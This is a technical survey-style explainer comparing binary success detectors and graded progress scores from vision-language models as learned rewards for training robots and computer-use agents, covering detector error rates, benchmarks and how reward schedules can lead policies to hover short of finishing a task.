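# Binary success detectors and graded progress scores as learned rewards for robots and software agents

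## How a model's judgement becomes a reward

Success detectors and progress scores are two kinds of learned reward for training robots and software agents. Both come from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores. The VLM receives the agent's instruction and a recording of what the agent did. A success detector outputs 1 if it judges the task done and 0 otherwise. A progress score is a graded estimate of how much of the task the agent has done. A training algorithm uses the resulting number as the reward and adjusts the agent to increase it.

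### The training loop

Suppose a robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its *policy* is the trained system that chooses its actions, usually a neural network that turns the current camera image and the instruction into the next movement. An *episode*, or rollout, is one attempt at the task, from its start to its end or time limit, and the *reward* is the number that the attempt earns. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes a batch of attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more probable and those in the worse-scoring ones less probable. The changed policy then tries again. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, ran this drawer task in simulation, and each of their main training runs took 40 rounds of 126 episodes, or 5,040 attempts.

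*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of the loop as finding the policy with the largest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many robot systems give a single reward at the end of the episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected sum is largest for a policy that succeeds often and quickly. The formula includes only the reward, so training finds behaviour that earns reward. Whether that behaviour opens the middle drawer depends on how closely the reward reflects whether the drawer is open.

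### Why the reward is often missing

A *ground-truth reward* comes from a reliable source on whether the agent did the task, either a simulator's internal state or a human who checked. Luo and colleagues have one because their simulator stores the position of every drawer, and an episode counts as a success when the middle drawer is open by at least 54 mm. A camera pointed at a real cabinet supplies only pixels. Roboticists have therefore either labelled episodes by hand or written reward functions for each task, and Lee and colleagues describe such functions as brittle and slow to tune. An engineer could fix a sensor to the drawer, but a robot that also folds towels and stacks cups would need something different for each of those tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, makes the same point about general-purpose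 policies, where the effort of designing rewards grows with every task the policy adds. Some tasks also have no crisp definition of success, as Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*.

A computer already holds its own state in machine-readable form, and for some software tasks that is enough to compute a reward. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks built for automatic checking, the reward is the share of a task's checks that pass, in effect a ground-truth reward with partial credit. Outside such tasks, desktop applications rarely expose a clear sign that a job is complete, as Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, and a check written for the elements of one web page does not carry over to another program. People cannot label enough runs by hand for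 training. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed roughly 800 hours of human work to produce reliable labels for 1,019 recorded runs, while one of the drawer training runs had more than four times as many episodes.

Hand-written checks can also be wrong. Among about 1,000 recorded runs, *SeekJudge* (2026) found 71 where a rule-based check and a model reached different verdicts. Humans who re-checked those runs without knowing which verdict came from the model agreed with the model more often than with the rule. The comparison leaves out runs where both made the same mistake, so it is stronger evidence that rules can be wrong than that the model is reliable.

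A VLM takes its task description in words, so the same model can score the drawer, the towel and the spreadsheet with no new engineering for each. Sumyk and Kosovan's system is a simple example. The agent carries out a task by clicking and typing. Qwen2-VL-7B, an openly available VLM, then receives the instruction and the final screenshot, but not the agent's actions or reasoning, and outputs 1 or 0. The system corrects this number for the VLM's known error rates and uses the result to update the policy.

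### Two scores for the same four episodes

Du and colleagues treated success detection as visual question answering. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on short clips, each paired with a question of the form "did the robot successfully do this task?" and a yes or no answer from human annotators. The model's answer can then be used as the reward.

A progress score requires a finer judgement than a yes-or-no verdict. It may be continuous, from 0 to 1, or have a few discrete grades. Lee and colleagues, for example, grade the state of the scene at the end of an episode from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 2 means a small but insufficient change, a 3 means good progress with one major requirement or several requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means all requirements are met. They call this grade discrete progress, whereas Liang and colleagues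 group it with yes-or-no verdicts under outcome models. For training, the important difference is whether the reward has any values between failure and success.

Four attempts at the middle drawer show what each signal would be if the judge made no errors. The distances are illustrative, but the 54 mm threshold for success comes from Luo and colleagues. They also count a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer, which starts partly open, moves more than 20 mm further.

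| Episode | What the robot does | Verdict | Progress, 0 to 1 | Grade, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Opens the middle drawer 60 mm | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Near miss | Opens the middle drawer 45 mm | 0 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Wrong-object failure | Pulls the upper drawer out 30 mm further and leaves the middle one shut | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing achieved | Closes the gripper on air beside the handle | 0 | 0 | 1 |

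The binary verdict separates the first row from the other three, which all get the same result. The progress score also ranks the near miss above the two attempts that left the middle drawer shut, but it is harder to assign because someone has to decide whether 9 mm is a minor shortfall, which would earn a 4, or a major one, which would earn a 3.

Wrong-object failures are even harder to score. Lee and colleagues' instructions for checking their labels give handling the wrong object as an example of a 1, but a few lines later they give wrong object identity as an example of a 3. On Luo and colleagues' drawer episodes, RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on their rubric, gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

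### Counting the judge's errors

A *false positive* is reward for an episode that failed, and a *false negative* is reward withheld from an episode that succeeded. Lee and colleagues show one of each for a robot told to pull out a drawer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained partly on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slumped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer. With a graded score, both errors can vary in size. A false positive is a failure scored well above what it achieved, and a false negative can withhold only part of the reward for a success.

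For a verdict the errors can simply be counted. Suppose that the robot makes 100 attempts and opens the drawer in 20 of them.

| | Detector outputs 1 | Detector outputs 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot opened the drawer | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Robot failed | 8 (false positives) | 72 | 80 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successes that the detector accepts, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts, here 8 of 80, or 10%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), two works on learning from noisy rewards, combine these rates into *Youden's J*, which is TPR minus FPR. J is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.8 in this example. *Precision* is the share of accepted episodes that succeeded, here 18 of 26, or 69%.

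Precision depends on the policy as well as on the detector, so a detector that works well for a competent policy can work badly for a weak one. In Lee and colleagues' own drawer experiment, the initial policy succeeded in about 10% of attempts. With the same TPR and FPR as in the table, the detector would reward 9 successes and 9 failures in 100 attempts by such a policy, so half of the attempts the algorithm reinforced would be failures.

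The FPR also averages over different kinds of failure. Many judges that would reject a gripper closing on air accept a wrong drawer sliding open. In the simulation of Luo and colleagues, one of the starting policies opened the wrong drawer in about 14% of its attempts. If the table included 14 such episodes and they accounted for all 8 false positives, the detector would accept 57% of wrong-object failures while its overall FPR was still 10%.

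A *threshold* converts a score into a binary reward by counting any episode that scores above it as a success. If only a 5 counts, the near miss gets no reward. If a 4 also counts, the near miss becomes a false positive, but successes that the model scored only 4 are now rewarded. Lowering the threshold can only add accepted episodes, so TPR and FPR can rise but not fall.

### From the reward to a change in the policy

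Several of the training methods in this field, among them Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), run the policy several times on one instruction and give each episode a *group-normalised advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the episode's actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. If the four drawer episodes form a group and a success detector scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation 0.5:

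success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = +1.5; each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5

Progress scores of 1, 0.83, 0 and 0 instead give advantages of about +1.0, +0.7, −0.9 and −0.9, so the near miss now has a positive advantage. Training on the verdict discourages pulling the middle drawer 45 mm open exactly as strongly as grasping at air. The progress score encourages that pull, which helps if it is a step on the way to a 54 mm one and does harm if the policy settles at 45 mm.

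When every episode in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) and *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both start from this problem. How often it arises depends on how good the policy is before training begins.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

A policy trained *from scratch* begins with no skill at the task and must find success by exploring. *Fine-tuning* starts from a policy that has learned from demonstrations, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. One of the starting policies of Luo and colleagues succeeds 17% of the time. With a perfect success detector and groups of eight attempts, a policy with that success rate fails every attempt in about 22% of groups. At a success rate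 of 1% the figure is 92%, and at zero every attempt fails, so no group carries a signal.

A general pretrained model can also fail at a task every time. Xu and colleagues tested a VLA that never succeeded at closing a microwave in simulation, and its success rate stayed at zero after ordinary GRPO. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a VLA that began reinforcement learning without first training on demonstrations of the task still had near-zero success in simulation after several million steps. So the useful distinction is whether the policy sometimes succeeds at the task, whatever its earlier training. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the same pattern outside robotics. Four training methods all failed when the starting model never solved the problem, but all worked when it solved it about 20% of the time. One of the four rewarded progress, but it estimated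 progress by having the model continue from intermediate points, and those runs also failed.

Unlike a yes-or-no reward, a VLM's progress score can credit a half-open drawer before any attempt has succeeded. It still needs failed attempts that differ visibly in how far they got. When Xu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no reward with progress scores from Robometer, a reward model trained on robot videos, GRPO still used only 20–40% of its groups, because a filter removed those with very low or very high average reward.

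Published work does not follow the pattern this reasoning predicts, in which a progress score matters most when a policy is trained from scratch and least when it already succeeds occasionally. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned simulated policies that had learned from demonstrations, and the policies improved faster with learned progress scores than with a learned success verdict. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*. They argue for the success detector because VLMs answer questions about images better than they estimate exact rewards, although their method adds a separate graded reward for exploration. The remaining questions are which signal produces the policy that completes the task most often, and what that signal produces when the judge errs.

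## How a vision-language model produces a verdict or a score

A VLM computes internal features from the images and instruction, uses them to assign a probability to every word it could write next, and writes its answer based on those probabilities. Researchers have built rewards from the features, the probabilities or the written answer. Which of these they use, and what labels they train on, affects how often the reward is wrong and on which attempts.

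### Ways to get a verdict

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the robot succeeded, as Du and colleagues did with Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM. To create the labels, people watched each recording and marked the first frame at which the task was done. When raters disagreed, a majority vote decided whether the robot had succeeded, and the median of their marks set the moment of success. The researchers then cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds, sampled eight frames from each clip, and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task done.

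An episode usually spans several clips, so the answers for each clip had to be combined. For robot tasks, an episode counted as a success if the first clip showed the task undone and the last showed it done. In a simulated house, where success can depend on a behaviour and not only on a final state, a "yes" on any clip was enough. Under this second rule, each additional clip makes it more likely that a failed episode is accepted. If a model wrongly accepts 5% of clips, and its errors on different clips are independent, it accepts about 40% of failed ten-clip episodes.

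A smaller classifier built for one setting can do the same job. For the simulated house, Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with a detector that passes 32 frames through an image-recognition network, adds the text of the task, and outputs a probability of success. Flamingo's advantage appeared when the instructions, camera angles or surrounding objects were unfamiliar. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by fine-tuning a VLM, freezing it, training several small yes-or-no classifiers on its internal features and merging their outputs. It reached 90% accuracy on simulated recordings that the team had assembled itself.

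Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used neither questions nor extra training. They started from CLIP, a type of model that turns images and captions into vectors and learns to place an image close to a caption that fits it. Their reward compares the current image with the goal and with a list of other goals:

p(goal) = exp(s_goal / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

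Here sₖ is the similarity between the image and goal k, the sum runs over the goal and its alternatives, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect p. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Since p is a share, it depends on which alternatives are in the list. Suppose a robot told to open the middle drawer opens the upper one instead, and the resulting image has a similarity of 0.28 to "the middle drawer is open", 0.30 to "the upper drawer is open" and 0.25 to "all drawers are shut". With τ at 0.01, the middle drawer gets a p of 0.12 and the detector rejects the attempt. If "the upper drawer is open" is missing from the list, p is 0.95 and the detector rewards the robot for opening the wrong drawer. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives at random from tasks that were possible in the environment and kept them fixed during training.

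In one set of experiments, larger vision-language models gave better rewards. Increasing the model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved precision at a given recall, and agents trained on the larger models' rewards did better on the real task. The wording of the goal also mattered. For opening apps on a simulated phone, a description of the finished screen worked better than a phrase that began with "open".

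A written "yes" or "no" hides how close the decision was. Before writing a token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model gives every possible token a raw score. Josef Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, built a success detector from the scores for "true" and "false". Apart from a tiny correction term, its output is

p(success) = exp(z_true / T) / [exp(z_true / T) + exp(z_false / T)]

where z is a token's raw score and T is 0.9, a value chosen on validation data to make the probabilities more accurate. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", the probability is 0.90. The model receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and the final frame from any additional cameras. It needs about a quarter of a second per episode because it writes no explanation.

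### Ways to get a progress score

Training a model to score progress requires labels for partly finished attempts, and few robot recordings have them. The easiest substitute is elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the first frame is close to 0 and the last is 1. These labels require no human work, but they are accurate only if the robot advances at a steady rate. If a demonstrator spends 200 of 300 frames reaching for a drawer handle, the label at first contact is 0.67 although the drawer has not moved.

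Lee and colleagues use a 1-to-5 rubric that does not depend on timing, so a single grade for the final state does not show when the progress happened. They chose five grades over a continuous score because people can apply the grades more consistently, after the two worked about equally well in a simulated comparison.

Other methods compare two frames and estimate how much closer to the goal one is than the other. The reward models VLAC and RoboDopamine train on such comparisons. This avoids having to decide what 40% done looks like. But if a developer adds up the differences to get total progress, errors in the same direction add up too. An overestimate of 0.01 on each of 50 comparisons makes the total 0.5 too high.

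A general-purpose VLM can also estimate progress from a prompt alone. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) first gave the model video frames in order and asked for a completion percentage at each one. The percentages rose steadily on almost every video, regardless of what the robot did. One explanation they offer is that models learn from ordered video and come to rely on the order. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore samples 30 frames, presents the first as a fixed reference point and shuffles the rest. The model writes a percentage for each shuffled frame in turn and can use its earlier answers. The reference frame is necessary because a shuffled video of a drawer opening contains the same images as one of a drawer closing. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also tells the model that the robot's skill is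 unknown and allows negative percentages for frames that look worse than the start.

To test GVL, Ma and colleagues introduced *value-order correlation*, which measures how well the predicted scores put the frames of an expert video back into chronological order. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. GVL's performance depends heavily on the underlying model. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran GVL on 33 sets of robot demonstrations. The average correlation was 0.57 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and about zero with Molmo2-8B, another open model. They attribute the open models' low scores to difficulty writing well-calibrated numbers, since the same models did much better when the team instead read the probability they gave to a single word.

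### Turning successful videos into failures

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations because they are mainly used to train policies by imitation. A reward model trained only on successful demonstrations could fit them by giving every video the top grade. Lee and colleagues therefore created failure examples from successful demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million real-robot demonstrations.

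The first technique keeps the video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes the video in detail, and a language model then proposes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove can be relabeled as a partial success at placing the pepper on the shelf, or as a complete failure at cleaning the pot. The second technique keeps the instruction and cuts the video off at several set fractions of its length. In both cases, a VLM checks the new example against the rubric and discards it if the grade does not fit. The training set also includes attempts from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several institutions run policies on real robots and score them from 0 to 100, and it contains 45,072 graded episodes in total.

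They measured the benefit of the constructed failures by training versions of the model without some or all of them. The smaller of their two models, with 4 billion parameters, had a mean absolute error (the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one) of 0.85 grades on the full test set. The error rose to 1.08 without the shortened videos and to 1.45 without either kind of constructed failure. On the RoboArena episodes alone, however, the three versions had almost identical errors of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80. Most of the rest of the test set came from the same process as the training failures, although people checked every test label. The constructed failures clearly helped the model recognise other constructed failures, but the experiment found no benefit on naturally occurring ones beyond what RoboArena's own failures had already provided.

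A plausible reason is that every video made this way still shows a competent demonstrator, so neither technique can produce a gripper slipping off a handle. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) came closer to this kind of failure in *Guardian* by altering the robot's actions in simulation, for example by leaving the gripper open or making the grasp imprecise. For real recordings, they too had to change the instruction or reverse the action.

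### Training progress, preference and success together

A failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame, but it is easy to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, built their training around such comparisons. They collected over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people, including many failures with no progress label. Their model is a 4-billion-parameter VLM that takes in two videos during training, each reduced to eight frames so that length cannot reveal which is better. It has three outputs:

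- *Progress*, for each frame of the first video. The target is t/T for demonstrations. The model spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the average over the bins is the score.
- *Success*, also for each frame of the first video. The target is 1 at the frame where the task ends and 0 before it.
- *Preference*, a single prediction of which video better carries out the instruction.

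Training minimises the sum of the three errors. Some pairs contrast a better and a worse attempt at the same task, which is how the unlabelled failures enter training. Others contrast videos of two different tasks under one instruction, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress target of 0 throughout, even if the robot did its own task perfectly. The rest use part of a demonstration played backwards, with falling progress targets, to imitate a robot undoing its work. After training, the model can score a single video.

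Value-order correlation does not measure how well a model tells a success from a failure, which a reward for reinforcement learning has to do. Tests with parts of this recipe left out showed that a model can put the frames of a successful video in nearly perfect order and still be poor at telling the two apart. On 976 recordings from three institutions, none of them in the training data, a version trained only on progress reached a correlation of 0.93, close to the full model's 0.94. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then tested whether the final scores ranked failed, poor and successful attempts at a task correctly, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair is in order and 0 when there is no relation. Progress training alone gave 0.31. Adding the preference output raised τ to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

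### What elapsed time misses when a robot errs and recovers

If a robot drops a bottle halfway through a task, then picks it up and finishes, labels based on elapsed time show progress rising even during the drop. A model trained on these labels learns to reward the drop. Playing video backwards provides some examples of falling progress, but a bottle that slips from a gripper does not retrace the path it took when the gripper lifted it.

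In October 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues published ReSTEP, a dataset for this problem, in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. It has 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours, of one type of robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked where each stage of the task began and ended, and which frames showed a mistake such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 263 episodes, and every episode ends in success.

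The labels start from the stages. Each stage covers a fixed part of the scale from 0 to 1, and progress rises in a straight line within it. During a mistake the label falls by β per frame, where

β = min(α, v / L)

α is the rate at which progress was rising before the mistake, v is the progress already reached, and L is the length of the mistake in frames. The v/L limit keeps the label from going below zero. Afterwards the label rises again, at whatever rate brings it to the end of the stage on time.

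If a robot drops the bottle at frame 140 of a 400-frame episode with four equal stages and starts to recover at frame 160, elapsed time puts progress at 0.35 when the bottle falls and 0.40 when recovery begins. The ReSTEP label instead falls from 0.35 to 0.30 during the mistake, then rises at twice its earlier rate to reach 0.50 at frame 200. The size of the decrease is a convention based on how long the mistake lasted, not how much work it undid, so a brief drop that breaks the bottle would lower the label less than a long fumble.

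Value-order correlation has the same flaw as the time-based labels, because it penalizes a model that correctly lowers its score during a mistake. Wang and colleagues instead computed the rank correlation between predictions and their own labels. They compared REMORA, their model with a memory of earlier frames, with SARM, an earlier progress model that they retrained on the same labels. On the bottle task, REMORA had a lower average error (0.033 against 0.035) and far less jumpy predictions, but SARM had the better rank correlation (0.98 against 0.96).

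The dataset allows a better test of how the models handle mistakes than these results provide. Mistakes make up about 3% of the annotated frames in the bottle task, so an average over all frames mostly measures ordinary progress. In the parcel task, only one of the 196 test episodes contains a mistake. Both models were also trained on the error-aware labels, so comparing them does not measure how much those labels improve on labels based on elapsed time. The case for the error-aware labels still rests on the argument about dropped bottles, which is strong, rather than on an experiment.

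### How accurate current models are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 episodes with 14 types of robot. Each model received the instruction and the video and graded the episode from 1 to 5. Their own RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error, at 0.67 grades, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.69. GPT-5 had an error of 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro 0.85 and the weakest model 1.61. Errors varied widely between sets of recordings, and RoboReward-8B was off by 1.39 grades on one set with a two-armed robot.

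*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on a narrower question, whether each attempt succeeded, using more varied material. It collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and 2 simulated, and kept the original success labels. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. A model that guesses scores 0.5. Youden's J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

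The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, which corresponds to a J of 0.54. Accuracy depended mainly on what a viewer had to notice. On one source, where large movements of objects usually settled the outcome, the best detector scored 0.95. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated and the decisive evidence may occupy a few dozen pixels, no detector scored above 0.60, a J of 0.2. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, but while it corrected 223 verdicts, it made 160 correct ones wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of one strong model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that the model tended to default to a verdict of success when the images were ambiguous, even when it reasoned at greater length.

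Specialised models did badly. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, below both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored 0.69. One of the I-FailSense models scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised models each with the general model it started from, and all five did worse.

RoboReward-8B leads on RoboRewardBench partly because the benchmark shares its data sources and its method of making failures with the model's training set. But the model trails on FailBench even on the 69 clips taken from RoboReward's own data, where it scored 0.71 against 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash. The difference in what the two tests measure must also matter. A model can have a low average error and still give poor verdicts, because grading a success 4 instead of 5 is a small error on a five-point scale but a false negative if only a 5 counts as success.

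FailBench did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but Josef Chen's evaluation of RoboJev covers several newer ones. He fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter VLM on 52,598 episodes. He then tested it on 268 held-out attempts by a robot type in the training data and on 459 attempts from labs and robots that were not in the training data. The table also gives *AUROC*, which does not depend on a threshold and is the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure.

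| Model | Input | Balanced accuracy, familiar robot | Balanced accuracy, new labs | AUROC, new labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames, plus final views where available | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| Same model before robot training | Same | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |
| Robometer-4B | Whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.818 |

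Robot training added seven points on the familiar robot and nothing in new labs, in line with what Navasardyan and colleagues found for other specialists. RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable in new labs, usually because they were too low. The general models had fewer frames, so the table may understate their performance. Chen examined the test sets while developing RoboJev, which could have inflated its results. Even so, no model reached 80% in the new labs, and newer general models have not obviously closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings.

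Some videos don't show clearly whether the robot succeeded. Chen also had one person label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and for 65 of them the person could not tell. RoboJev's 93% accuracy on this set was measured only on the other 135. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* that reward models can also give the same recording contradictory scores when the instruction is paraphrased. Chen did not test RoboJev for this.

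Progress scores can also be inaccurate. In the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (June 2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested three progress models on RoboArena recordings: GVL running on GPT-5, RoboDopamine, and ReWiND, which learns from demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. For each task, they added up a model's scores over each attempt and checked whether the totals ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as human evaluators had. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. The models ordered 72–77% correctly when the robot had to pick up and place an object, but only 52–62% when it had to use a tool.

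Tian and colleagues conclude that the models over-reward bad behaviour. The ranking test alone cannot show this, because a model could also misorder attempts by scoring the good ones too low. The evidence comes from individual videos, in which scores rise as the task progresses despite damage along the way. In one, a robot lifts a lid as instructed but knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid, and all three models' scores keep rising. In another, nuts spill beside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND continue to increase.

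Adding videos of real failures to GVL's prompt improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, while written descriptions of typical failures made almost no difference. For pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included frame-by-frame scores showing where the reward should have dropped.

### One model can supply both signals

A developer can turn any of these progress scores into a verdict by choosing a threshold, but the conversion can lose a lot of information. In the new labs, Robometer's score ranked a random success above a random failure 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 60% with a threshold of 0.5 (see the table). A different threshold would probably have separated successes from failures better.

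Conversely, a detector's probability can be used as a graded score. TOPReward, by Chen, Harrison and colleagues, gives an ordinary VLM the start of a video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, then measures the probability that the next word is "True". It repeats this with longer and longer portions of the video. The reward is the logarithm of the probability, which spreads out small values. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 are both close to 0, but their natural logarithms are 4.6 apart. To draw a progress curve, the team rescales each episode's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Even a failed attempt then reaches 1, so only the unscaled values can be used to compare attempts.

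Published results conflict on how well this works. With Qwen3-VL-8B, Chen, Harrison and colleagues report a value-order correlation of 0.87 on the 33 sets of demonstrations, slightly above Robometer's 0.84. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested TOPReward with a model of the same name and size on their own recordings and got about 0.4, against more than 0.9 for Robometer. The two teams used different recordings and types of correlation, but each team's own method came first in its test.

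A probability of success also differs from progress, and Josef Chen warns against reading RoboJev's output as a measure of how far the robot got. The middle drawer is again an example, since it was 45 mm open and success requires 54 mm. A detector that can measure the gap precisely gives this attempt a probability near zero, just as it would if the drawer were shut. A detector that cannot judge the distance might give it 0.5. The near miss then gets a higher score only because the detector's estimate is uncertain, and a better camera angle could lower that score.

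## How the output is paid out during an episode

A VLM can score progress at every moment of an attempt, but a developer has to decide when the robot receives that score as reward. Training maximises the sum of these rewards, so even with a perfectly accurate score, a robot can learn either to finish a task or to stop just short of it, depending on when it receives them.

### Four schedules for one score

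Suppose two robots each have 100 steps to open a drawer, and both reach a progress score of 0.9 at step 20. One stays at 0.9 until time runs out. The other finishes opening the drawer at step 21, which raises its score to 1 and ends the episode. The table shows each robot's total undiscounted reward from step 21 onwards, and includes a success verdict for comparison.

| What the developer pays | Robot that hovers | Robot that finishes |
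|---|---|---|
| Success verdict, once at the end | 0 | 1 |
| Progress score, once at the end | 0.9 | 1 |
| Full score at every step | 72 | 1 |
| Change in score at every step | 0 | 0.1 |
| Score minus 1 at every step | −8 | 0 |

If the reward at every step is the full score, the hovering robot receives 0.9 for each of 80 steps, while the robot that finishes receives 1 and no further reward. Discounting does not solve this. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from hovering is still about 50 times the return from finishing. Finishing gives the higher return only if the factor is below about 0.1, and the algorithm would then ignore almost everything beyond the next step. A more accurate VLM would not help either, since every score in the example is correct.

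The problem arises only when success ends the episode. If the episode always ran to step 100 and the finished robot kept collecting 1 per step, it would earn 80 against the hovering robot's 72. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed termination. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone does not accumulate, and a binary reward called BiMI is also given only once.

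Giving the full score as a reward at every step can still work when the robot learns only from recordings. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer's scores this way on two tasks, with a mix of successful and failed recordings. On average, the resulting policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. Their algorithm imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be valuable, so the policy is unlikely to learn hovering if the recordings contain none.

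A one-time reward can also favour a near miss. Suppose the final pull on the drawer works 40% of the time and otherwise knocks the drawer shut, which returns progress to 0. If the developer rewards only the final progress score, holding still at 0.9 yields 0.9, while pulling yields 0.4 on average. The robot should then pull only if it would succeed more than 90% of the time. If the developer uses a success verdict instead, holding still yields 0, so any chance of success makes pulling worthwhile.

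### Paying for changes in the score

Without discounting, the changes in score over an episode add up to the final score minus the starting score. The robot therefore receives nearly the same total as it would from a single reward at the end, but it receives each part at the step that produced it, which helps algorithms that evaluate individual steps. If the drawer slides shut again, the robot loses exactly the reward it gained by opening it.

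If a reward function rewards progress but doesn't penalize setbacks, a robot may learn to lose and regain the same progress repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal. The bicycle rode in small circles and could collect reward forever without reaching the goal, because it was not penalized for moving away.

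*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VLLR, a method that rewards a robot only when its progress score exceeds the highest score so far in the episode. The reward is the difference between the two scores, so a robot that repeats the same loop gets nothing after the first time. However, a single score that is wrongly high can block later rewards. If a vision-language model mistakes another object for the target and outputs the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the robot receives 0.8 for the mistake and then nothing for real progress until its score exceeds 0.9.

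After the attempt ends, VLLR removes such peaks by comparing each score with the median of its neighbours. In this example the neighbours of 0.9 have a median of 0.15, so the method discards the 0.9. Because it needs later frames, it cannot correct a reward at the moment the robot acts. A mistake that lasts for most of the comparison window would remain, since the median would be high too.

Discounting changes what payments for changes reward. If Φₜ is the progress score after t steps and the episode lasts T steps, the discounted sum of the changes is

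Σ γᵗ(Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) = (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ_T₋₁) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ_T − Φ₀

The right-hand side contains a small reward for the score at every step. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which introduced the RoboDopamine reward model, concludes that this reward encourages a robot to reach high-scoring states and stay there instead of completing the task. That conclusion is too strong for the hovering example, where finishing still adds 0.1 and hovering adds nothing, but it holds when the quickest way to a high score leads to a state from which the robot can't finish the task.

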